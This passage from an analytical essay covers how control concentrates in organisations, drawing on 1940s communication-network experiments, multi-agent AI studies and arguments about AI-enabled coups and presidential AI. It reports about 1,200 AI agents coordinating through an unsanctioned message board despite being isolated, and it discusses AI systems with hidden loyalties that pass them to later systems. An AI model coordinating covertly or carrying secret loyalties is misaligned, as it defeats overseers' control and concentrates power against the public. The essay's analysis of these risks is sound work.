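More worryingly, Park found that the choice of vendor affects which trade-offs can be changed. In dilemmas about the welfare of third parties, pressure reversed GPT's recommendation in 78 per cent of cases and Claude's in 11 per cent. In a separate ranking task, Llama put shareholders first in 69 per cent of answers before alignment training and 28 per cent afterwards, while the share putting customers first rose from 8 to 42 per cent. An organisation that changes its supplier may therefore change its priorities without anyone deciding to. These were small models answering short, invented questions, so the percentages may not apply to larger systems or real decisions.

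In the grants agency, control could pass to several people. If the vendor's training makes the system rank families with children above pensioners, that ranking affects grants in all ten regions. The vendor may never have thought about damp houses, in which case its model is a leading part even though nobody chose the outcome. If a technician at head office writes the instruction "put urgent cases first" and defines what counts as urgent, she may influence more grants than any regional manager. If the committee's chair writes the instruction instead, he can shape what the other members see before they vote.

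Such an influence can also be harder to detect than a manager's. The committee knows that each manager wants money for her own region, and it can compare her reports with those from the other nine. A system that applies the same instruction to all 3,000 weekly applications favours the same kind of case in every region, so comparing regions would not reveal the bias.

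## Who ends up in charge: experiments on communication networks

An AI system that summarises every file gains influence because everything the committee learns passes through it. Psychologists studied how such a position affects the person in it long before an AI system could hold it. In the late 1940s Alex Bavelas, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described groups by who could communicate with whom, and called a position central if it was close to all the others. Harold Leavitt, a doctoral student at MIT who credited Bavelas with the idea, then tested whether the person in the central position becomes the leader.

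### Five students and a symbol

In *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance* (1949), Leavitt put 100 undergraduates into groups of five. The students sat around a table with partitions between them and could communicate only by passing written cards through slots. Each student had a list of five of the same six symbols. Each list lacked a different symbol, so only one symbol appeared on all five lists, and the group had to find it. A trial ended when every member had switched on a light for the symbol he thought was correct, and each group did 15 trials. Leavitt published the main findings as an article in 1951.

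Leavitt created four networks by closing some of the slots, and he ran five groups in each. In the *circle*, everyone could write to two neighbours. The *chain* was a circle with one link missing, so the two people at the ends had only one neighbour each. In the *wheel*, four people could write only to a fifth in the centre. In the *Y*, one person had three neighbours, one of whom was also the fifth member's only contact.

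All four networks need at least eight messages, four to bring the information to one person and four to send out the answer. If everyone sends one card at a time, the circle can finish in three rounds, although it then uses 14 messages. The wheel needs five rounds, because the centre has to send the answer to four people one after another. On this reasoning the circle should have been the fastest network.

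| | Circle | Chain | Y | Wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of each group's fastest correct trial (seconds) | 50 | 53 | 35 | 32 |
| Average of each group's fewest messages in a correct trial | 19.6 | 11.2 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Average errors per group in the last eight trials | 7.6 | 2.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Members, out of 25, who named the most popular choice as leader | 6 | 12 | 17 | 23 |
| Average enjoyment of own job, out of 100 | 66 | 62 | 58 | 47 |
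| Enjoyment in the central position | – | 78 | 95 | 97 |

Speeds varied so much within each network that Leavitt did not think he had properly tested the differences between networks, though the gap between the circle's and the wheel's fastest trials was statistically significant.

The result for leadership was much clearer. Of the 25 people who worked in wheels, 23 thought that their group had a leader, and all 23 named the person in the centre. Only about half of the circle members named anyone, and their choices covered all five positions. Leavitt had not appointed a leader in any network, and he moved the central position around the table from group to group, so the physical seat cannot explain the result. Only five people occupied the centre of a wheel, but it is unlikely that all five happened to be natural leaders.

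### How the centre came to lead

Leavitt's explanation starts with who learns the answer first. In the wheel this should always be the person in the centre, because everyone else's information comes through him. In the chain a neighbour can tie with the middle person but cannot beat him, and in the circle everybody has the same chance. Members soon notice where the answers come from. The outer members of a wheel learn to send in their symbols and wait, while the central person learns that the others depend on him. Wheel groups had usually settled into this routine by the fourth or fifth trial. Chain groups took longer, and circle groups never settled into a consistent routine.

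The outer members helped create the arrangement that put someone else in charge. They sent more messages about how to organise the work than central members did. In one, the sender told a neighbour to send only the answer because the sender was at a dead end. Central members sent more orders and requests for information.

Some people became central to the decision without wanting to. In a few chain groups, the middle person tried to avoid responsibility by passing all the information to a neighbour. This occasionally worked, but at least one middle person gradually realised that he was the key member anyway.

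A person can be named leader without having effective control. The central person could affect how the group worked and what the others believed, but the correct symbol was already fixed, so he could not choose it as head office can choose the size of a grant.

Some students realised that they could save time by sending the one symbol they lacked instead of the five they had. Someone thought of this in two of the circle groups, and all five members of each group adopted it. Someone also thought of it in four of the wheel groups, but only one of those groups adopted it fully. At least one wheel member who suggested it was ordered not to use it. These are very few groups, but the results suggest that a good idea may spread less easily when it has to pass through one person.

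But a wrong answer could easily spread from the centre. Each wrong symbol was missing from only one person's list. Suppose the central person misreads a message from the member who lacks the triangle, and announces that the answer is the triangle. That member knows this is impossible, but the other three have a triangle on their lists and nobody else to ask, so one mistake produces four wrong lights. Leavitt thought that members who depended on the centre would also come to accept its answers uncritically. Circle members, who each heard from two people, made many more errors but corrected 61 per cent of them, compared with 37 per cent in the chain and 38 per cent in the Y.

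### The network or the lack of a plan

The circle was slower than the wheel even though it could in principle have been faster. In *The Impact of Certain Communication Nets Upon Organization and Performance*, Guetzkow and Simon (1955) examined whether a network limits a group's performance however well its members organise themselves, or only makes it harder for them to agree on a good method. They used the same kind of task, in which each member holds some of the information and the group has to assemble it, make a decision and issue orders. They concluded that restricted channels harm performance mainly by making it harder for a group to organise itself.

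Leavitt's questionnaire results fit this conclusion. When he asked whether the group could become more efficient, 17 circle members said it needed to plan or organise, compared with three in the wheel and none in the Y. Yet circle groups sent only 15 messages about organisation in total during the trials, compared with 45 in the wheel. Wheel groups also had an easier plan to agree on, because the open slots practically forced them to organise around the centre.

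These findings weaken the case for the regional offices that exchange reports. Those offices did better than a single centre in the roofing example, but the calculation assumed that they all followed the same rule. Leavitt's circle groups did not find a common routine in a session of about 50 minutes. People may therefore accept a central decider because it is easier to organise around one, even if they could eventually do just as well without one.

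Groups with more time and more channels did not always develop a centre. Shaw and Rothschild (1956), in *Some Effects of Prolonged Experience in Communication Nets*, kept groups in the same network for several days. Where everyone could write to everyone, most groups developed a routine in which each member sent information to all the others. Groups in a star, the same network as Leavitt's wheel, organised themselves around the centre. Groups in a third network, where each member could reach several others but not all, seemed completely disorganised.

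Plentiful communication therefore did not usually produce a single centre, even over several days. This supports the distinction between information that flows to one decider and information that flows to everyone. But results from the wheel do not show that information alone makes someone a leader, because the person at the centre receives everything and is also the only link between the others. An experimenter could separate these two advantages by sending one member a copy of every message while leaving the others free to write to each other. If members still chose that person as leader, information would be the likelier cause.

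### Harder tasks and higher stakes

In a 1964 review of the network experiments, the psychologist Marvin Shaw found that centralised networks did better on simple tasks but worse on complex ones. He explained this by overload, since a complex task gives the central member more than one person can handle. Four incoming cards with symbols on them are easy to deal with, but a manager who has to combine reports from 125 subordinates faces the same kind of limit as the central member on a complex task.

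An overloaded central person may perform badly and still keep the position. In a wheel, nobody else can collect the information, so the other four have to wait, however slow the central person is. Poor performance gives the group a reason to change the network, but in these experiments only the psychologists could change it.

The experiments reveal little about power outside the laboratory. The groups were small, the tasks were short, and everyone wanted the same correct answer, so no student had a reason to hide a symbol. A regional manager, by contrast, may benefit from exaggerating her region's needs. The central person in the experiments also could not close a slot, promote a friend or keep his place after the session ended. The experiments are good evidence that people come to treat a central person as their leader, but they cannot show whether he could keep control if the others wanted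 it back.

### Groups of AI agents

AI agents are systems that carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser and adjusting to what they find. Developers often make several of them work together. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of arranging agents across nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks, testing 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. The researchers gave each arrangement the same tools and instructions and matched the total amount of reasoning, so a group could not perform better just by doing more work.

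In the centralised arrangement, one agent, the orchestrator, divides the task among the others, checks their work and combines it. In the decentralised arrangement, all the agents exchange messages over several rounds and reach a decision together. Independent agents do not communicate, and their outputs are joined without being compared. The table gives the relative change in the success rate when a group replaces a single agent.

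| Task | Single agent's success rate | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% | −3% | −5% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% | −42% |

On the sixth set, tasks done at a computer's command line, independent agents did 2 per cent better than a single agent and centralised groups did 19 per cent worse. Kim and colleagues used only 20 problems for each combination of model and arrangement on these and the software tasks, so small differences on either set mean little.

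On average, groups did almost exactly as well as single agents, but the results varied widely. In financial analysis, one agent could study company filings while others looked at the news and at a firm's operations, and the orchestrator could then combine their findings. In the planning tasks, however, each step depended on the one before. To build a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and made the wall. A centralised group assigned the recipe, the inventory and the building to three agents, although only the builder's work was necessary.

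Kim and colleagues also scored each set of tasks for complexity. Financial analysis and Minecraft planning scored almost the same, at 0.41 and 0.42, yet financial analysis gained the most from group work and Minecraft planning lost the most. For AI agents, therefore, the contrast between simple and complex tasks is too crude to explain when groups help. Whether the parts of a task can be done separately seems to matter more. When they can't, a single agent that remembers everything, the most centralised arrangement possible, may do better than any group.

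The best-supported finding is that once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time, adding others tends not to help. If this still holds as models improve, developers will have less reason to divide work among several agents.

### How errors spread among agents

By one measure, errors grew 17.2 times as much among independent agents as in a single agent, 7.8 times as much in decentralised groups and 4.4 times as much in centralised ones. These figures estimate the extra work that results when coordination fails, based on records of what the agents wrote. It is easy to read too much into them as an argument for having a centre, because the proportion of failed tasks was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. If one agent failed 50 tasks out of 100, a group might fail 55 to 65.

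Kim and colleagues also used a single value of this measure for each arrangement, whatever the task, so it is hard to separate the spread of errors from the arrangement's other features. After they controlled for other aspects of coordination, the measure by itself had no significant relationship with success.

There is better evidence that checking helps, whoever does it. Groups with an orchestrator or with rounds of discussion made 23 per cent fewer factual errors on average than single agents, while independent agents made 5 per cent more. Centralised groups were somewhat better than decentralised ones at avoiding contradictions and at remembering earlier information. But unlike the centre of Leavitt's wheel, the orchestrator did not reduce the number of messages. Centralised groups took about 28 turns to complete a task, decentralised groups 26 and single agents seven.

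The orchestrator did not need to know more or reason better than the agents it directed, either. In web research, centralised groups with a weak orchestrator and strong workers did better than those with a strong orchestrator and weak workers, and this held for all three companies' models. With Anthropic's models, a weak orchestrator directing strong workers even did better than a group made up entirely of strong models.

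Leavitt's students had to work out who was in charge, but here the researchers made one agent the orchestrator from the start. The study is therefore better evidence of which arrangement works than of how control becomes concentrated.

It also covered only small groups. Kim and colleagues estimated that, with a fixed budget, having more than three or four agents leaves each one with too little capacity to reason well, because the number of turns grows faster than the number of agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) puts the most efficient size for building applications at about eight agents. Each agent processed the least text at that size, and beyond it the burden of coordination outweighed the gain from sharing the work. The two results are hard to compare because they measure different things, and neither study included groups nearly as large as one that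 formed without permission in July 2026.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by the AI evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had coordinated through an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. One agent became a key coordinator, but it sent only about 10 per cent of the assignments on the board during its active periods. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts on to others.

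Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) described the group as a "sprawling hierarchy" with a boss. "Sprawling hierarchy" fits better than the idea of a boss. In a sample of 30 agents' records, nine had at some point received work that originated with the coordinator. That is a lot of influence for one agent among 1,200, but the coordinator was far from directing the whole group.

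These agents were designed to be even more separate than Kim and colleagues' independent ones, since nobody was supposed to combine their work. But they shared a system for installing software, and they used it to leave each other messages. The same could happen in the grants agency if its rules require ten regional managers to decide independently but all ten save their files in one shared folder. The managers' decisions may then depend on one another, or on whichever manager the others have started to follow, even though the organisation chart still shows ten separate offices.

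## Why a well-informed centre also needs its orders carried out

Suppose the grants committee reads every file on the day it arrives and orders the northern office to refuse all grants in a town that voted against the minister. The regional manager thinks the order is illegal and ignores it. One inspector keeps losing the paperwork, another resigns, and a clerk sends the order to a newspaper. The committee has excellent information, but its order isn't carried out, and houses in the town still get new roofs.

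Harry Truman predicted that when Dwight Eisenhower became president, "Poor Ike" would sit in the Oval Office giving orders and nothing would happen. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, quotes the remark to argue that the real limit on presidents has been practical rather than constitutional. Generals can ignore orders too, though Truman thought the army was different. In Executive Functions' *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith, Rozenshtein recalls that the telegraph let Abraham Lincoln direct battles from Washington and reach General George McClellan quickly, but McClellan ignored his messages.

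Several writers on AI think that this obstacle may shrink or disappear. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Rulers and managers have needed many people to carry out their decisions.
2. Those people can refuse, delay, leave or talk, and this has limited what rulers can do.
3. AI may become able to do the work instead.
4. AI may do whatever the person directing it wants.
5. The limit will therefore weaken.

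History offers cases for testing premises 1 and 2. Premises 3 and 4 are mostly forecasts.

### How far refusal has limited rulers

Large undertakings have needed many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million, according to *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Stead and Hobbs add in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that leaders have relied on people who could turn against them. Heads of state have relied on generals, intelligence services and senior officials, and company leaders have relied on boards and senior executives.

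There are also clear cases of refusal, such as when the heads of the US Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service declined to audit people on Richard Nixon's enemies list (Point of Order, *The Unitary Executive (Part I)*, 2026). *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) lists scandals that came to light only because employees or officers spoke up, including the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib.

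Rulers have needed people's cooperation, but they have often obtained it even for atrocities. At My Lai, soldiers had already killed the villagers before anyone exposed the massacre. The Khmer Rouge found enough people to murder a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. Rulers may not need much cooperation, either. 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes seized a country by persuading other forces not to intervene.

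The number of people involved can still make a big difference. Imagine an order that fails if anyone who has to carry it out refuses. Each person has a 10 per cent chance of refusing and a 2 per cent chance of telling a newspaper, independently of the others.

| People needed | Chance that nobody refuses | Chance that somebody tells a newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 64% |
| 20 | 12% | 33% |
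| 5 | 59% | 10% |

Real officials watch one another, so they tend to refuse together or not at all. A ruler can also replace officials who refuse, which makes refusal a weaker check than these figures suggest. Replacing people is much less useful against leaks, because one leak is enough to expose a secret and a dismissed official may have more reason to talk. A ruler with something to hide therefore gains a lot from involving fewer people, even if nearly all of them would have obeyed.

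### Whether AI can do the work

80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that AI could perform all human tasks by 2047, but not until 2116 did they give the same chance that it would automate all human occupations. The two questions are so similar that it is hard to rely on either date.

The US government's inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI on 13 April 2026, and agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. An entry could be a tool that transcribes meetings or one that decides claims, so we cannot infer from the total how many officials have become unnecessary. O'Keefe and his co-authors, who worry about such systems, conceded in May 2026 that AI had yet to transform how the executive branch works.

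The Regulatory Review's *Challenges of the Chainsaw Approach to Public Sector Automation* argues that the Trump administration's rush to automate will fail, partly because agencies are losing a generation of experts. An agency that dismissed its inspectors might find that the software needed someone who knew about the builder's suspicious quotes.

AI also creates a new need for cooperation, because it runs on chips and data centres that other people make and maintain. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia had 83 per cent of the market for AI chips by value in early 2026, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A ruler who replaced a million officials with AI would depend on fewer people, but some of them would be much harder to replace than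 an official.

The argument doesn't require AI to replace everyone, however. In the table, cutting the number of people from 50 to five raises the chance that nobody refuses from almost nothing to more than half. Five people may be enough for reading files and making payments, though not for occupying a city.

### Whom an AI system obeys

O'Keefe and his co-authors give several reasons why officials resist illegal orders. The law protects them from punishment at work if they refuse, a later president's prosecutors might charge them if they obey, and they have their own moral and political commitments. None of these reasons would apply to an AI system by default. They expect developers to design government AI systems to obey their superiors and keep secrets, which would mean fewer leaks.

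Existing systems are less obedient than this. The 1,200 OpenAI agents formed a group in July 2026 although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. In Park's experiment, Claude Haiku hardly ever changed its recommendation under pressure. These examples give some reason to doubt that a leader can count on obedience, though neither involved a government's orders, and a system that gives unwelcome advice might still carry out the decision. 80,000 Hours suggests that such doubts could deter people from using AI to seize power, since it might turn on them.

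Rozenshtein replies that the systems only have to be more obedient than people. The comparison is fair but leaves out how the failures are distributed. Fifty officials can each judge an order separately, whereas fifty copies of one model may behave almost identically, so in the table they count as little more than one person. If the model's developers have trained it to refuse illegal orders, a leader gains nothing by replacing one copy with another, but if they have trained it to obey, no copy will object.

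Whether the limit weakens therefore depends heavily on who trains the model and what they train it on. For example, O'Keefe and his co-authors ask whether Congress could require government AI to comply automatically with court orders. That might restrain a president more reliably than officials do. Rozenshtein points out that developers still have to work out how to teach a model what it means to follow the law.

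The supplier may also refuse, as an official might. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* describes how the US Defense Department retaliated against the AI company Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, including by trying to designate it a supply-chain risk. A government can avoid this problem by using a model that anyone may download, because the developer cannot withdraw it. Rozenshtein makes this point about Meta's Llama 2.

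### AI-enabled coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, apply the argument to the most deliberate case, in which a small group seizes power. *The Coup That Arrived Early*, a critical reading of their report, summarises the report's three main risk factors as AI workforces loyal to an institution's leader, AI systems with loyalties that are hard to detect, and exclusive access to advanced capabilities.

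A workforce loyal to one leader would remove the check that soldiers and officials provide when they put the law first. 80,000 Hours warns that a military might openly train its AI systems to follow a head of state or an official rather than the law. Because this would be done openly, legislators could in principle object before the systems entered service.

Hidden loyalties would make that kind of objection much harder. A system might appear to serve the whole institution while favouring whoever had influenced its training. 80,000 Hours adds that such a system could pass its loyalty on to later systems it helped build. The organisation chart and written rules would be accurate but would not show who had effective control.

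Exclusive access means that a few people have much more capable AI than everyone else. Parliaments, courts and rival companies might then lack the tools to detect what the group is doing or to respond in time. The three factors reinforce one another, since a secret loyalty is easier to hide from people with weaker tools.

No AI-enabled coup has taken place, so the case for this danger rests on argument and on comparisons with ordinary coups. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that mature democracies almost never have coups. In *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Davidson discusses a judgement-based estimate that an AI-enabled coup is about 10 per cent likely over the next 30 years.

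*The Coup That Arrived Early* argues that events have already made part of the report's framing out of date, and that the institutions meant to prevent these risks may reproduce them. The dispute over Anthropic lends some support to this view, since it concerned who may set limits on military AI. But a government that pressures a supplier has not seized power by doing so. Even a successful coup would give a group control of only one government, and 80,000 Hours notes that no single institution makes all the world's important decisions today.

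### The unitary artificial executive

An elected president may want closer control over the government without trying to seize power. Under the *unitary executive* theory, the US Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to control everyone who exercises it. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held that the president may remove commissioners of the Federal Trade Commission and other "independent" agencies without cause. Point of Order stresses that removal is only part of the larger question of whether a president may direct officials.

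The ruling increases the president's formal authority. Rozenshtein's essay, written before the ruling, is about effective control. He thinks presidents have never had such control over some 400 agencies and nearly three million employees, and he describes how AI could provide it.

Federal employees write their emails and memos on centrally managed government systems, so a model could read them. The White House could train a second model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, and agencies could require officials to clear their proposals with it. A president has time for perhaps 20 or 30 major issues, but the second model could also supply a presidential "opinion" on every wetland permit and organic food label. White House staff would occasionally show the president a sample of its decisions and correct it.

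Rozenshtein thinks AI will also expand what presidents can do, through more frequent emergencies, automatic enforcement of every rule, mass persuasion, and secret military systems that act too fast for anyone to check. Closer control over officials would make each of these powers more effective, because a president could use them through every agency at once.

His main observed case is evidence that a White House wanted to use AI to monitor its staff, but not that the president gained control as a result. In the essay he describes how the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, used Llama 2 to classify employees' replies to an email about resigning or returning to the office. In Executive Functions a few weeks later, he said that he knew this only from public reporting, that he did not know how far DOGE had got, and that its work was largely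 a "shambles".

In the interview, Goldsmith objected that a model can't follow preferences that keep changing. His example was a second American strike on a boat in September 2025, which Donald Trump later said he would not have wanted. Rozenshtein guessed that Trump would have ordered it, so even an expert could not say with confidence what a model should have predicted. Goldsmith also argued that presidents learn from their departments' deliberations, and that a sensible president might prefer a model trained on a trusted defence secretary. He doubted that the government was competent to build such a system within three to five years.

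Rozenshtein replied with a narrower claim, that AI might be just the next information technology to strengthen presidents, and that even a 10 per cent increase in their power would matter a great deal. He thinks AI would work best on individual cases, which by his estimate make up perhaps 99 per cent of the executive branch's actions. For instance, a model could already score every asylum application, and a president could make it as strict or as generous as he liked.

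This narrower claim is convincing for decisions that resemble one another, but the sampling meant to keep the model accurate would be slow to catch errors in rare ones. Suppose the grants committee trains a model on its own past decisions, lets it decide 3,000 applications a week and checks 30 at random. If the model mishandles a type of case that occurs three times a week, each week's sample has only about a 3 per cent chance of including one. The committee would take about 34 weeks on average to find the problem. By then, the model would have made about 100 wrong decisions with the committee's authority, none of which its members had wanted.

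In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026) expects sending information up to the president to change more than sending preferences down. He imagines a single model in the Oval Office that draws on classified and unclassified data through separate agents, perhaps one for each department, and advises the president directly. Most current rules on government AI would not bind the president because they come from executive orders and agency directives, though privacy rights and the law on presidential records still would. DiNapoli also worries that a flattering model could create an echo chamber, and asks whether a president who deferred to the model would be abandoning his constitutional duties.

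His model would help the centre receive and process information, but people would still have to carry out its orders. Lincoln had a better picture of the war than earlier presidents could have had, but McClellan still ignored him. Rozenshtein's model deals with that problem, but it might apply the preferences of a president who knows little about the case. A White House with both models would come closest to meeting all three conditions for concentrated control.

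Not everyone would regret that. Goldsmith pointed out that voters elect the president but not the officials who resist him. According to The UnPopulist, some progressives as well as conservatives have supported the unitary executive for this reason. Rozenshtein replies that people should imagine the same power held by a president they oppose. He also thinks the balance between president, Congress and civil servants may reflect what the public wants better than one person can.

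Governments can also use AI to give officials more freedom. Programmable Mutter's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* contrasts systems that enforce a leader's commands with reforms that let officials respond to obvious needs and help revise the goals. Both may use similar technology, but they differ in who can overrule whom.

### How control and information feed each other

A centre that controls reporting can demand more records, design the forms and punish staff who leave things out. The information lets it see who has ignored an order and write the next one more precisely, which gives it more control over those staff. Goldsmith described DOGE as a model of this process, in which a White House body enters an agency, extracts information and passes it up so that the White House can impose an order.

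This kind of feedback loop can level off. Suppose we could measure head office's information and control in points, and a new records system gives it 10 more points of information. If each point of information yields half a point of control, and each point of control yields half a point of information, each gain in information is a quarter of the one before. The gains shrink from 10 to 2.5 to about 0.6, and total about 13 points. If both yields are 0.9 instead of a half, the total is about 53. If both are 1.1, each gain is 21 per cent larger than the last, and the gains keep growing until something outside the loop stops them.

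Nobody has measured these yields in a real organisation. Information from Walmart's satellite network led to more central decisions, and DOGE's emails were an attempt to use control to get information, but neither case shows the whole loop. Such loops plausibly exist, but it is much less certain that any of them can sustain itself indefinitely.

The loop slows when control brings the centre less information or information brings it less control. Frightened staff may stop reporting honestly, so that more control brings less information. Courts can forbid a centre to collect certain data or act on it. O'Keefe and his co-authors warn that AI may carry out a decision before a court can block it, leaving people to seek compensation afterwards. Judges may also struggle to understand what they are reviewing. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) argues that technological change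 forces agencies to become more sophisticated, which makes them opaque to courts and Congress. He says the law has responded with more procedures, which slow agencies down without ensuring democratic control.

A rival centre can gather its own information and refuse to help. Congress could in theory do both, but its members have to agree first, which puts it at a disadvantage against a president. A supplier such as Anthropic can act faster than Congress, though it answers to its owners rather than to voters.

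Staff may also leave, and when experienced people go, the centre loses their local knowledge. But the people most likely to resign over an order are often those who would have refused to carry it out, so the remaining staff may be more obedient. This makes resignation a less dependable check on the centre than refusal.

Technical limits matter too. In an interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Rose Hadshar said that a shortage of computing power could slow down turning money into AI labour, though she still expected it to be much faster than hiring people. She also thought that if AI gave people extremely unreliable information, they might stop using it and avoid the worst outcomes. She feared that it would be only somewhat unreliable, so people would keep using it.

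### Concentration without a coup

Hadshar thinks power could become extremely concentrated even if elections continued. In the story she told Qureshi, small groups inside political parties still choose the candidates, but they rely on biased AI systems from large technology companies and pick people those companies like. Most voters have no jobs, so they choose whoever promises the best benefits. Meanwhile a handful of people make the decisions about foreign policy and investment, so voters keep their formal authority but lose most of their effective control.

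80,000 Hours gives an economic reason this might happen. Governments have a selfish interest in healthy and productive citizens, who pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. That interest would weaken if AI companies paid most of the tax. Strikes would also achieve little once machines did the work. People might not notice the change if they relied on AI advisers biased towards the companies that built them.

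Qureshi objected that people who had fought for decades to gain political power would be outraged to lose it. Hadshar agreed that Americans would probably keep the vote, but her story illustrates how it could stop mattering. The story is not evidence that any country is on this path. She also said she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI never advanced beyond its current level. She expects the danger to come from AI that can do most or all human work.

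Some forces work against the concentration of power. If competition stays strong, ordinary people may get access to nearly the best models, and AI may help large groups agree on what they want and act together. Most powerful people also stand to lose if a smaller group overtakes them. The experts 80,000 Hours consulted disagree about whether seizures of power, economic change or damage to people's understanding matters most. Hadshar is inclined to worry more about deliberate actors, but expects all three to combine.

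### How dangerous concentration is

Stead and Hobbs have proposed a threshold for the extreme case. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, they must use that power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A president who directed every agency through AI would not have crossed this threshold if voters could replace him and his successor could switch the system off.

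*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly argues that handing decisions to AI does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, other ways of doing the work, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Each step from delegation to permanent loss needs its own evidence. In the grants agency, a committee that lets AI decide every application can recover if it still has trained inspectors and can cancel the contract. Recovery becomes much harder once the inspectors have gone and no other supplier can read the files.

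Concentrated power has ended in the past, but perhaps it can end only while it has rivals. Hadshar notes that other countries conquered Nazi Germany, while the Soviet Union lost out to competitors with different systems. A single power that dominated the world would face neither threat. AI might also help a regime outlast its founder. Both are reasons to take seriously the possibility that such power could be permanent, though neither has yet been tested.

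80,000 Hours ranks extreme concentration of power among the world's most pressing problems, but it also describes how concentration could reduce other risks. A sole AI developer would have no competitors and so less reason to neglect safety. If one country held all the power, there would be no risk of war between great powers. If only one actor had access to dangerous capabilities, fewer people could use AI to make biological weapons. Spreading powerful AI widely might therefore prevent extreme concentration but make one of these other disasters more likely.

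80,000 Hours considers it unclear whether concentrating power would increase or reduce the other risks from AI overall. It argues that the struggle to become the only power could itself lead to recklessness, and that regulation and international agreements might reduce those risks without a dictator. Wider access to AI models could also help people defend themselves, if developers can make the models safe enough. The uncertainty seems justified, partly because the dangers of the struggle would come before most of the benefits, which depend on concentration being complete.

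There is also a middle option, in which several people share control over a powerful system without each having a copy. For example, a laboratory can keep a dangerous pathogen in one freezer and require two people to open it.

However, even sharing control has to favour somebody. Hadshar points out that audits for hidden loyalties could stop a company from staging a coup, but could also remove a way for a well-intentioned company to disable its systems if a government abused them. Government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for a company to seize power but easier for an official to do so.

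## Dividing decisions and information as a check on the centre

An institution can share control by dividing the right to decide, the information behind decisions, or the means of carrying them out, such as staff, money and computers. In the grants agency, the committee could approve grants while the regions kept the files and a separate office made the payments, so that nobody could pay a grant alone. But if the agency divides only one of the three, whoever holds the other two may still control the outcome.

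### Dividing one thing and leaving the rest

The US Constitution gives the states and Congress, not the president, the power to set election rules. In March 2026 President Trump ordered the federal government to list eligible voters and the Postal Service to deliver mail ballots only to people on the list. WCBI's *Federal judge halts Trump's election executive order* (2026) reports that a federal judge found in June that the order violated the separation of powers. Under the order, a state could still have posted a ballot to anyone it considered eligible, but because states have no postal service of their own, the ballot would have arrived only if the federal list included that person.

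Johnson (2026) reports in *SCOTUS tosses one of two injunctions against Trump USPS mail-in ballot rules* that the Supreme Court dismissed one of the states' lawsuits in August by six votes to three. The majority held that the states could not sue because the disputed sections placed no duties on anyone outside the executive branch. Whatever its legal merits, this reasoning shows why control of the means matters, because a president who controls ballot delivery can change the effect of a state's decision without giving the state any orders.

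Companies can make separate decisions while relying on the same information. Suppose the same people apply for similar jobs at 20 firms, and each firm interviews the quarter of applicants it ranks highest. If every firm ranked applicants independently at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. If all 20 firms bought the same ranking from one supplier, 75 per cent would get none, and the supplier's model would determine who those applicants were.

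Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated such a market with real CVs. Even when each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview. That could happen without any error, since 20 perfect judges of the same job would all pick the same quarter of applicants. But an applicant whom the models all wrongly underrate also gets no interview at any of the firms.

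### Two signatures or one

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) examined how different ways of dividing a decision combine people's mistakes. If two reviewers each approve a proposal with probability p, independently of each other, it passes with probability p² when both must approve it and 1 − (1−p)² when one approval is enough. The difference, 2p(1−p), is the chance that the reviewers disagree, because a disagreement blocks the proposal under the first rule and passes it under the second.

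Suppose half of the agency's applications deserve a grant, and each reviewer approves 80 per cent of the deserving ones and 30 per cent of the others. A second reviewer reads a file only if the first reviewer's verdict does not decide the application.

| Who has to approve | Deserving applications refused | Undeserving applications approved | Readings per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 30% | 1.00 |
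| Both of two | 36% | 9% | 1.55 |
| Either of two | 4% | 51% | 1.45 |
| Majority of three | 10% | 22% | 2.37 |

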